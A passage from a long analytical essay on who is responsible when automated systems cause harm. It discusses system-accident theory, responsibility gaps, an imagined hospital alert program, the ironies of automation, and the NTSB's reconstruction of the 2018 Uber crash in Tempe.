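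Leveson also argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A train whose brakes often come on by mistake is unreliable, but it is fairly safe because it stops. Software can reliably meet its specification and still be unsafe, as the Florida crash may show.

Dobbe extends the theory to a scandal in the Netherlands, where authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud and used a risk-classification system that discriminated by ethnicity and income. In his analysis, no part of the system represented what a false accusation would do to a family. This observation is useful, but the discrimination would have been wrong even if officials had received excellent feedback, so a theory of control explains only part of what was wrong.

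Perrow and Leveson disagree about whether extra controls help. Perrow argues that a new safety device is another part that can interact with the rest, and one of the failures at Three Mile Island was in a safety device. Leveson argues, and Kroll and colleagues accept, that an extra control can make a system safer if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep the control and the model consistent. Both Perrow and Leveson recommend removing the danger where possible. Perrow points out, for example, that engineers don't need to put pools of spent nuclear fuel on top of reactors. That leaves the question of how well anyone can model a complicated system in advance, which neither theory can settle by itself.

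### Guns, boundaries and drones

Some social theorists question whether people and machines act separately at all. The French sociologist Bruno Latour rejected both slogans in the American gun debate, that guns kill people and that people kill people. Somebody holding a gun can do things that neither the person nor the gun could do alone, and may form intentions the person would not otherwise have had, so Latour treated the two together as a new agent. Kroll and colleagues cite him in connection with a similar point about cars, that seat belts protect drivers, but drivers who feel safer may also take more risks.

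The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who studied people struggling with photocopiers, argued that people draw the boundary between person and machine and are responsible for where they draw it. She held that people and machines shape each other in different ways, so she did not treat them as equals.

*Drone Errans* (Chandler, 2018), a talk about a century of failed pilotless aircraft, applied this kind of thinking to crashes. Its examples include a drone that sank off San Diego in 1937 and an American spy drone that crashed in El Salvador in 1985. Chandler argued that what looks purely technical about drones depends on politics and on human action and interpretation. The word "unmanned" makes the people involved easy to overlook.

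These arguments give investigators good reason to distrust the boundaries they inherit, but they don't show that components no longer matter. Someone who agrees with Latour that a person with a gun is a new kind of agent can still ask whether the gun's safety catch worked.

### Which conclusion the premises support

The four premises support the modest conclusion. If a driver's attention depends on the software, and the software's maker decides how to check that attention, then an investigator who examines each separately can miss the reason for a crash. We can't tell from the examples so far how many accidents are like this.

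The strong conclusion also requires the premise that facts about how parts fit together are never facts about a part. The commentary on Perrow's theory objects that the interface between two parts can count as a part. An engineer who lists the Tesla's attention check as a component can then say that this component was faulty, even though the facts of the crash are the same. It is just as easy, after almost any accident, to write a requirement that one of the parts did not meet.

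The boundary of the system can move too. *Work with Technology*, a chapter on operators and their machines, calls the decision about how much to include "entirely pragmatic". That is sensible advice for planning a study, but it means the same accident may belong to a car and its driver in one study and to the whole car industry in another. It is then hard to say that the accident really belongs to either.

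A more careful version of the strong conclusion still holds. In the calculation above, collisions increased tenfold because the driver's misses coincided with the software's. The same driver might miss different obstacles with different software. The one-half in the calculation therefore describes the pair, and a description of the driver or the software alone would not include it.

Kroll and colleagues make a similar claim when they call safety an "emergent" property, meaning that it is simple to describe for the system as a whole and needlessly complicated to describe in terms of components. This is a claim about which explanations are best. It doesn't support their further claim that responsibility for accidents "vests with the system as a whole", because explaining how a harm happened does not settle who should answer for it.

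### The argument applied to AI

Kroll and colleagues give a recent and unusually full statement of the joint-system view for AI. Besides objecting to the attempt to make models reliable, they argue that "alignment", or training a model to behave as its developers intend, mainly improves how a component performs. They regard many audits and documents about models as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", because nobody has shown that these make outcomes safer. They also refuse to treat danger "from AI" as a disaster in itself, or to discuss danger from hypothetical future inventions, when doing so distracts from how people use particular systems.

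One of their reasons is that a better model can make a system more dangerous. If a program recognises people more accurately, for example, a government can use it for more effective surveillance. Their other reasons are six lessons from past disasters: organisations underestimate risks, reward growth ahead of safety, rush their work, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility down to operators.

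Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX had already worked well in a military tanker. But it worked differently in the airliner, and Boeing did not tell pilots about important differences. Fatal crashes followed. The subsystem's success in the tanker was poor evidence of how it would perform in an aircraft with different equipment and differently informed pilots.

Other examples fit the argument less well. Kroll and colleagues cite two events to show that safe components do not make safe systems. On a space shuttle mission, a crack turned one electronic part into another, so the control modules interpreted the same sensors differently. In the other event, a badly formatted security software update stopped computers around the world. Connections between the parts made both events worse, but each began with something defective.

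Perrow's complaint about conditions A and B also applies to the findings of Kroll and colleagues, who identify rushed work and suppressed warnings before many disasters and say that these conditions are widespread in information technology. If so, many technology companies must have them without suffering a disaster. Measuring how much each condition raises the risk would require comparing companies. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the absence of accidents does not prove that a system is safe.

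They want test results to affect a company's decisions, so critics inside the company need access to information and enough power to delay a release. Their model is site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. Managers agree in advance how much disruption they will tolerate, and delay new features if a service exceeds the limit. They can override the rule, but the process is deliberately burdensome and includes a formal review.

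Kroll and colleagues also recommend STAMP, but they caution that the method may need to change for AI models, which often learn their behaviour from examples, whereas engineers usually write down the procedure a conventional machine should follow. They also warn that people may mistake a completed analysis for proof of safety. Their emphasis on the surrounding system presents a further difficulty, because the more decisions a model makes without people, the more an investigator needs to know about the model itself.

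### When one part really is broken

Some accidents come from a single broken part. Perrow himself calls accidents caused by component failures "vastly more frequent" than system accidents. He thinks they are the usual kind in mining, manufacturing and dams, and that they are preventable. A critic may reasonably ask why investigators should study a whole organisation when they can replace a part.

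Defenders of the joint-system view can reply that they accept that parts break, and that a broken part is one way to lose control of a process. They also want to know why one failure was enough to cause harm and why nobody had dealt with it. During the investigation of the 1986 Challenger explosion, the physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated how a rubber seal would fail in the cold. A few engineers had repeatedly warned about launching in temperatures below those the rockets were designed for, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from stopping the launch. A better seal would have removed that danger, but the next warning would have been just as easy to ignore.

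This reply works for Challenger because there were warnings. It is weaker if its defenders apply it to every accident. After the accident at the overgrown stop sign, studying the highway department is worthwhile only if there is reason to think it has neglected other signs too. If every broken part counts as a failure of the system, no accident could be evidence against the joint-system view.

An organisation can make ordinary failures more common, which is a better reason to look beyond the broken part. Perrow describes a large reinsurance company that found it could make more money by moving premiums between currencies than by collecting them. It hired more traders and cut the number of property inspectors. The remaining inspectors had too little time to rate the risks properly, and the company encouraged them to sign up dangerous properties so that it would have more premiums to trade.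 Losses from fires and explosions rose, but the profits from trading more than covered them. An investigator at any one of those fires might have correctly blamed a single faulty part, but to explain why there were more fires, she would have had to look at the currency trading.

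## Four answers to who is responsible

The reinsurance company's currency trading helps explain why there were more fires, but that doesn't settle whether the traders are responsible for the damage. People who agree about the causes of an accident have given four answers to the question of who is responsible. Some hold the people who designed and deployed the machine responsible, some accept that sometimes nobody is, some spread responsibility over everyone involved, and some argue that a human is always responsible.

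An imagined case makes these answers easier to compare. A hospital buys a program that calculates a risk score from each patient's pulse, breathing and blood tests, and alerts the nurses if the score gets too high. Because the program is always running, managers let nurses do their rounds every four hours instead of every two. One night, a patient's infection gets worse in a way that was rare in the records the company used to train the program. His score stays low, so no alert comes. His nurse takes the silence as a sign that he is stable and sees other patients first. She reaches him too late to save him, though he could have been saved two hours earlier. The company had warned the hospital in writing that the program would miss some patients, but nobody told the nurse.

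On the joint-system view, the death came from a combination of the program's inability to detect the problem, the longer gap between rounds and the nurse's trust that no alert meant no problem.

### The people who designed and deployed the system

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame for something they could barely control, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to help protect the people inside.

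One of her examples is Three Mile Island. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps, but the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generators, and the tank they had to rely on instead stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The President's Commission later described systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

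Elish shows how rules can produce this result without anyone intending it. Under American certification standards, an aircraft's autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover the aircraft, the autopilot has still worked correctly by that standard, so the failure can only be the pilot's. She thinks this is how the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, came to be blamed.

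Elish had earlier studied the history of autopilots and cruise control with Tim Hwang in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Data & Society, 2015). They observed that the focus on human responsibility persisted even as automation replaced more of what humans did. US aviation rules still make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and Elish notes that courts have consistently upheld this. She and Hwang therefore thought driverless cars were unlikely to cause a legal crisis. But they wanted the liability debate to focus more on designers and engineers, who know far more about these products than buyers do.

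Ryan and colleagues describe the same danger with the term "liability sink", an operator who absorbs the blame for a program's outputs that they did not create and may not understand. They analyse two systems, partly to prevent such unfair blame. One is a program that helps doctors predict which other illnesses a patient with diabetes may develop.

Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 article *Accountability in a Computerized Society* helps explain why it is hard to hold anyone else accountable. Elish summarises its four barriers: many people contribute to a program, programs have bugs, people blame the computer, and companies own software without being liable for it. In the hospital case, the company might say that a hundred people worked on the program, that all software has bugs, that the computer missed the patient, and that its contract excludes liability. Elish adds that operators may be left with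 the responsibility that nobody else has taken.

On this view, the hospital's managers and the company are responsible for the patient's death. They decided how often a nurse would see him and what the program could detect. The nurse had to work within those decisions, and nobody had told her that the lack of an alert was only weak evidence that he was safe.

Operators do not always take the blame. Elish gives the example of the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. When a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error suggesting that it hadn't, so the technician gave the patient more. The lawsuits were against the manufacturer, and a *New York Times* headline attributed a death to a "Computer Mistake". Elish points out that the technicians could learn of the malfunction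 only from patients who felt pain. Also, by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. The nurse could not see the program's mistake either. But if the program met its specification, she would lack the technicians' best defence, a proven error in the software.

Even if the nurse had little control, it doesn't follow that anybody else had more. The company's engineers did not know that the program would miss this patient, and the managers knew less about it than the engineers did. One reply is that they all controlled the decision to use it. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports the view that people are responsible precisely because they choose to deploy a system they neither understand nor control. The managers couldn't have foreseen this particular death,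 but they had it in writing that the program would miss somebody, and they made the rounds less frequent anyway.

This reply is persuasive if the managers had a safer alternative. But if nurses on two-hourly rounds used to miss more dying patients than the program does, the managers could say they chose the arrangement that saved more lives. The complaint against them would then be only that they failed to pass on the company's warning.

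### Sometimes nobody

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. They have to know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives. With ordinary products, the manufacturer hands control to the user through instructions, which describe what the product will do. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down his house is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. Sometimes nobody is responsible. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, and her signals take 20 minutes to arrive, we wouldn't blame her when it falls into a hole.

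Matthias thinks machines that keep learning while they work make such cases more common. One of his examples is an office tower with lifts that adapt to the traffic, perhaps by waiting at the 34th floor during a week-long conference there. The lifts learn by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Suppose a lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Even a mathematical proof that the average wait will become as short as possible would not rule out one very long wait.

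Having a person check every decision would often defeat the purpose of the machine. Matthias mentions a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to check its answers, nobody would need the program. He concludes that society must either give up such machines or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close, and he considers giving them up unrealistic.

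Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. According to the summary in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017), programmers can't fully predict or control what such a weapon will do, and a commander's orders don't fully determine it. Punishing the weapon makes no sense because it can't suffer. The philosopher John Danaher adds that people may have a strong impulse to punish somebody even when nobody deserves it, which he calls a "retribution gap".

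In the hospital, a follower of Matthias would say that nobody is responsible if the program kept learning on the ward and no longer matched the version the company tested. The argument is weaker if the program stopped learning before the hospital bought it. The company could then test the exact version in use, although tests might still not reveal every kind of patient the program would miss.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps and argues that machines can create them without learning. Bureaucracies and companies were creating them before AI. The table applies the four gaps to the hospital case, assuming that the hospital is public.

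| Gap | What is missing | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The engineers, managers and nurse all have a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their conduct to other people | The nurse cannot tell the family why she got no alert |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a public body's decisions | The managers cannot explain a program that the company keeps secret |
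| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | The engineers think only about accuracy, and nobody considers how nurses will interpret silence |

Closing one of these gaps may leave another open. Even if the company fully explains why the program missed the patient, it may be that nobody deserves blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias's view "fatalism" because he treats the problem as intractable. They believe people can reduce all four gaps by designing machines and organisations for "meaningful human control".

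A machine's unpredictability does not necessarily excuse the person who chose to use it. Nyholm gives the example of a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm. If its owner knows he cannot predict what it will do and switches it on anyway, we can reasonably hold him responsible for the harm. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, either the harm is blameless, so no blame is missing, or someone such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator is indirectly to blame.

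To decide which of these applies to the hospital, we would have to know how much care was enough. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI to bridges, which sometimes collapse even though the engineers took every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that it is not yet clear whether we can set standards of reasonable care for AI as we do for bridges. Ryan and colleagues also find little agreement on good practice in developing safe machine learning.

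This supports a modest version of the gap. Without a standard, neither the patient's family nor the company can easily show whether the company tested its program enough. But this doesn't support Matthias's stronger claim that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close the gap, because once engineers and regulators agree on a standard, a company that ignores it is negligent in the ordinary sense.

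### Everyone in the network

In 2016 the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed "faultless responsibility" for harm that results from many actions that are neither good nor bad in themselves. Under his proposal, everyone who helped to cause the harm is fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* compares his approach to theories of collective responsibility. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* quotes his summary of the idea from a later article with Mariarosaria Taddeo: "With distributed agency comes distributed responsibility".

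In the hospital, this makes the engineers, the managers and the nurse all responsible, along with anyone else whose contribution mattered, such as the people who compiled the training records. None of them can avoid responsibility by blaming the others. The engineers would have a reason to find out how nurses use the program, and the nurse would have a reason to ask what it can't detect.

Nyholm reports that Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin would spread responsibility even more widely, by holding all users of automated cars responsible together and having them pay through a tax or compulsory insurance. They argue that everyone who uses such a car creates the same risk, and that only bad luck distinguishes those whose cars hurt someone. Nyholm doubts that shared responsibility would satisfy people who want to see an individual punished.

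A more general objection is that we can agree that responsibility is distributed without knowing how to distribute it. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. After talking to users, Tay began to post racist and misogynistic comments, and Microsoft had to shut it down. One analysis put the responsibility mainly on the designers, the developers and the people who decided to release it. But it isn't obvious why the users who talked to Tay should be much less responsible. Floridi's proposal would make all of these people fully responsible by default, so it doesn't help us compare their responsibility.

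*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* offers a good reply. It recommends separating the ways we hold people responsible and applying different ones to different people. When an autonomous weapon breaks the rules of war, for example, its manufacturer might have to compensate the victims, while the commander who deployed it might lose a chance of promotion. After the patient's death, the company might compensate the family and the managers might lose their bonuses. The nurse might only have to explain what she did, so that the hospital can learn from it.

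It may still seem harsh to call the nurse fully responsible when she did nothing wrong. Floridi can reply that his kind of responsibility doesn't imply fault. That makes the proposal fairer, but it also means he is not contradicting Matthias about blame. Someone could believe both that everyone in the network should help put things right and that nobody in it deserves blame.

### Always some human

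Nyholm thinks philosophers see responsibility gaps because they imagine machines acting on their own. He agrees that an automated car is a fairly sophisticated agent, since it pursues a goal, responds to its surroundings and follows traffic rules. But its passenger chooses the destination, lawmakers and designers choose the rules, and somebody can stop the car or change its software. He compares the car to a small child raking leaves because a parent told her to. The child does most of the work, but they are acting together and the parent is in charge. If an adult and a child rob a bank together on the adult's initiative, we hold the adult responsible even if the child has the gun.

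For Nyholm, the real difficulty is to work out which humans are most responsible. He suggests asking:

- Who is supervising the machine?
- Who can start it, stop it or take over from it?
- Whose preferences does it follow?
- Who is in the best position to observe what it does?
- Who understands, at least in general terms, how it works?

He would also consider who owns the machine and what roles people have. In the hospital, most of these questions lead to the managers, who decided what the program was for and could have stopped using it, and to the company, whose engineers understood it and could update it. The nurse could best observe the patient, but she couldn't see what the program had missed.

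Nyholm's answers can favour a manufacturer. After the Florida crash, Tesla insisted that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm describes a similar case and thinks it makes sense to hold the driver responsible, because the driver is supervising the car and would take over if necessary. Elish would see a possible moral crumple zone. They need not disagree in principle, since Nyholm assumes a driver who can take over, and Elish doubts that people in such a role usually can.

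Nyholm accepts that there could be a genuine responsibility gap if people lost control of an advanced robot, or if a military robot appeared on a battlefield out of thin air. Among other critics of the responsibility gap, Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates one. Kiener (2025) argues that when AI causes harm, there is often an abundance of responsible people rather than none.

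According to Champagne's *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), Peter Königs accepted in a 2022 article that responsibility gaps may exist but thought that we need not worry much about them. A manufacturer, programmer or operator who was careless or malicious is to blame in the usual way, so a gap can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious.

Champagne objects that nobody can admit there is a responsibility gap and remain indifferent to it, because a gap, like a calamity, is bad by definition. This argument depends too much on the word "gap". If lightning kills somebody, nobody is responsible, and we regret the death without thinking that a culprit is missing. Champagne's better argument is that people take less care if they expect to escape blame. But Königs would still blame anyone who was careless, so people would still have a reason to be careful. Champagne replies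 that no amount of care can limit what a truly autonomous robot does. He admits, however, that nobody has yet built a robot that makes its own decisions in this sense, and the hospital's program certainly doesn't.

Finding a responsible human can be even harder when many people contribute to an outcome, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in 1980. Sometimes the difficulty is only practical, because nobody recorded who did what. In other cases, we can know everything each person did and still not know whom to blame.

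To see how, suppose that the program had scored the dying patient correctly, at 8 points. When the hospital installed it, nurses got an alert at 5 points or more. Over the next two years, five managers in turn received complaints about false alarms, and each raised the threshold by one point:

5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 10

The patient's 8 points were no longer enough to trigger an alert. If any one manager had refused, the threshold would have been 9, and there would still have been no alert. Each of them can truthfully say that the patient would have died whatever they had done, so none of the five changes is a "but for" cause of the death.

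The test that Porter and colleagues recommend is better for identifying causes. Any four of the five changes would have been enough to prevent the alert, and each is a necessary part of such a set, so all five count as causes. But the test can't be used to measure how much blame a manager deserves for a small and apparently sensible change.

A committee can approve a program that every member thinks it should reject. Suppose the hospital's rules require a committee of three to approve the program only if it is accurate, the ward has enough staff to respond to alerts, and the nurses understand its limits. One member doubts only the accuracy, another only the staffing, and the third only the training. If they vote on each question separately, each condition passes two to one, and the committee approves the program.

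| | Accurate? | Enough staff? | Nurses understand? | Would approve alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

The committee approves the program, although every member would have rejected it. Some philosophers think that in such a case the group can be to blame even when none of its members is. *Responsibility Voids and Cooperation* rejects this view in discussing a similar case, about a university committee that awards tenure. It argues that if each member reasons sensibly as an individual, the result may be a tragedy, but the group is not to blame unless its members are.

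One answer to the problem of many hands is to look for whoever should have coordinated the others. As Ryan and colleagues report, Thompson recommends giving separate bodies the job of oversight. If the hospital's directors asked nobody to keep track of the alert threshold, they may be responsible for the omission, even though none of them touched the program. This approach works best inside one organisation. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, a reply to Nyholm, points out that the development of automated cars often involves complex networks with no clear hierarchy. The same could be true of the hospital's program if one firm collected the patient records, another trained the model and a third sold it. Such a network may have no equivalent of the hospital's directors.

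### What the causes leave open

Everyone in this dispute can accept the same joint-system explanation of the patient's death, so that explanation can't establish who is responsible without an account of what makes people responsible. *A Logical Study of Moral Responsibility* gives two conditions, involvement in the outcome and a chance to avoid that involvement. The joint-system explanation shows that the engineers, managers and nurse were all involved. It can also provide evidence about what they could have avoided, for example by showing what the nurse could see. But it can't establish how much we may fairly expect of a nurse, or whether responsibility requires fault.

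Each answer therefore needs a further premise, and each premise gives an investigator something different to find out.

| Who is responsible | Extra premise | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Designers and deployers | Responsibility belongs to those who had most control over the conditions of the accident | Who chose the program, the length of the rounds and what to tell the nurses |
| Nobody | People are responsible only for harm that they could foresee and control | Whether anyone could have foreseen that the program would miss such a patient |
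| Everyone in the network | Helping to cause harm is enough for responsibility, even without fault | Whose contributions mattered |
| Some human | People who put a machine to work, and can stop or change it, answer for what it does | Whose purposes the program served, and who could have switched it off |

Someone could accept the joint-system explanation and still assign all the responsibility to the nurse, by adding the premise that the last person with a chance to prevent a death must answer for it. American aviation rules come close to this premise by making the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft that a computer flies most of the time.

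Some of the disagreement is about words, since people who say that nobody is responsible usually mean that nobody is to blame, while Floridi means a responsibility that doesn't require fault. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones. *Responsibility gaps and technology* suggests that the problem comes from how we think about responsibility, not from advanced technology.

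Another disagreement is about foresight. Matthias excuses the manufacturer of the lift because it could not have predicted that particular wait. Courts often use a less demanding test for proximate cause, which requires only that the kind of harm was foreseeable. The hospital's managers could not have known which patient the program would miss, but the company had told them it would miss some. If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough, it is hard to accept that nobody was responsible for this death. It would be easier to accept if the company had tested the program thoroughly and had no reason to think it would miss anyone.

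The nurse could have checked the patient earlier, and with hindsight she should have. Whether it is reasonable to blame her depends partly on how well people in her position can keep watching for a machine's rare mistakes, and we can't learn that from a theory of responsibility.

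## Could the operator have prevented it?

It may be fair to blame operators who could have stepped in when the machine went wrong and didn't, but if the role itself prevented them, the fault lies with whoever designed the role. An investigator therefore has to find out whether a person who was paying attention would have had time to act, and whether people can keep paying attention to a machine that hardly ever needs them.

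### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the best-known argument that operators can't prevent such accidents. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers often regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. But designers make mistakes too, and they leave operators with the tasks they could not automate. These are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

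Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners tend to overshoot in both directions. Someone who has spent years watching an automated plant may perform like a beginner, and she will have to take over when something has gone wrong and the task is harder than usual. She may also know too little about what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which an operator who has to act within seconds cannot do.

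Watching is also hard, because even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens, according to laboratory studies of vigilance that Bainbridge cites. Alarms can help operators notice a problem, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Managers can require operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

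A computer may also make decisions faster than a person can, and from more information. The operator then cannot check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If managers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is hard to see why they should trust human judgement to check it. Bainbridge calls this checking "an impossible task". The argument is stronger for a chemical plant than for a car, where the operator may only have to see that somebody is in the road.

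Her remedies include giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. She thinks the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at work. For failures that leave only a few seconds to act, she thinks engineers must provide a reliable automatic response. If they can't, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

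*The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) uses case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persist with newer technology. A blog post, *AI and the ironies of automation*, extends them to office workers who monitor AI agents, but it is an opinion piece with no new data.

### Why people stop checking

People who supervise a machine that is usually right tend to check it less, a tendency researchers call automation complacency. Checking takes effort and nearly always confirms that the machine was right. Skipping a check usually has no consequences, so operators get no sign that they are checking too little.

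The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reviews research on operator complacency. Researchers had found evidence of it in simulated industrial monitoring, in air traffic control and in aviation crashes, and the NTSB itself had found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. Researchers found less of it in simple tasks. People were also worse at detecting failures when the machine rarely failed. The NTSB gives no figures for the size of these effects, so we can't use its review to estimate how much less an operator will notice in a particular car.

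Even so, the effect of rare failures has an awkward consequence for engineers. In the earlier worked example, the car hit one obstacle in 20,000 as long as the driver stayed attentive. Suppose that engineers then make the software ten times better, so that it misses only one obstacle in 10,000. Because it so rarely fails, the driver now misses half of the obstacles that the software misses:

1/10,000 × 1/2 = 1/20,000

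The car hits as many obstacles as before. These numbers are invented, and a smaller drop in attention would have preserved some of the improvement. But if the manufacturer tested the software alone, it would see the tenfold gain and miss the drop in attention.

People can also check too much. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study in which performance was worse with a computer's help than without it. The operators made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer added to their work.

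### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's driving software was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. The software had been driving for about 19 minutes, and the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct the crash.

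| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
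| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software detects an emergency but suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; alert sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It normally used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever the object's classification changed. It also treated unknown objects as stationary, and its designers had not included crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. As a result, the software did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

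At that point, the software was designed to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took control. Uber included the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The software didn't alert the operator when the delay began, and the car travelled about 60 feet during that second.

After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its braking limit. If it couldn't, it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually. Uber had therefore ruled out hard braking when a collision was certain and braking could only make it less severe.

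About six seconds before the impact, the operator looked down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone at the start of the trip. She looked back at the road about one second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and braked 0.7 seconds after.

The operator told investigators she had been using the tablet for reporting problems. But the tablet's data showed no interaction near the time of the crash, and other records showed that her account had been streaming a television programme for the whole trip. She spent 34% of the time looking down while the car was moving on public roads, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes.

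### The safeguards Uber removed

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency brake, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Zwetsloot and Dafoe attributed the disabled brake to commercial pressure, while Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB technical reasons. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize commands if both systems issued them.

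Volvo simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and begun braking 1.4 seconds before it. Even when the driver did nothing, the simulated car missed Herzberg in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested the same model on a closed course with a moving dummy and found that it either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

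Uber had also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one operator watched the road while the other recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then introduced the tablet, which made recording easier, and gave both jobs to one operator. This allowed it to run more cars, but the person watching the road sometimes had to look away from it, and there was nobody in the next seat to notice if she picked up a phone.

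Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used recordings from cameras inside its cars to identify 18 operators who had broken its phone rules. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. It usually checked recordings only after somebody reported a possible violation, and it kept no record of how many it checked. We therefore can't tell what share of operators broke the rules, but Uber already knew that some did.

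### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving software because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and not doing enough to prevent complacency. It attributed all three failures to the company's poor safety culture. Other contributing factors were that Herzberg, who had drugs in her blood, crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona's transportation department did too little to oversee automated vehicle testing.

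The operator comes first in this list, and prosecutors later charged her, but the NTSB doesn't assign fault. US law also prohibits using the board's accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. In an added statement, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, attributed complacency to managers as well. He thought Uber removed the second operator because everything had been going so well.

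The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", but also described it as deliberate. Both may be true, since a person may decide to watch television because she no longer expects to have to intervene. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. But she had put the phone in place before the drive began, and we can't tell from one operator's behaviour whether she would still have done so if the car had made more mistakes.

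The half-hour limit on vigilance explains even less, because she looked away from the road before half an hour had passed. Her longest look away, 26.5 seconds, came about 23 minutes before the crash, when the car had been on public roads for only about a quarter of an hour.

### Would an attentive driver have stopped?

Tempe police concluded that the crash was "entirely avoidable" (Claims Journal, 2018). They calculated that an attentive driver could have reacted 143 feet before the point of impact and stopped 42.6 feet short of Herzberg (*Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash*, Los Angeles Times, 2018).

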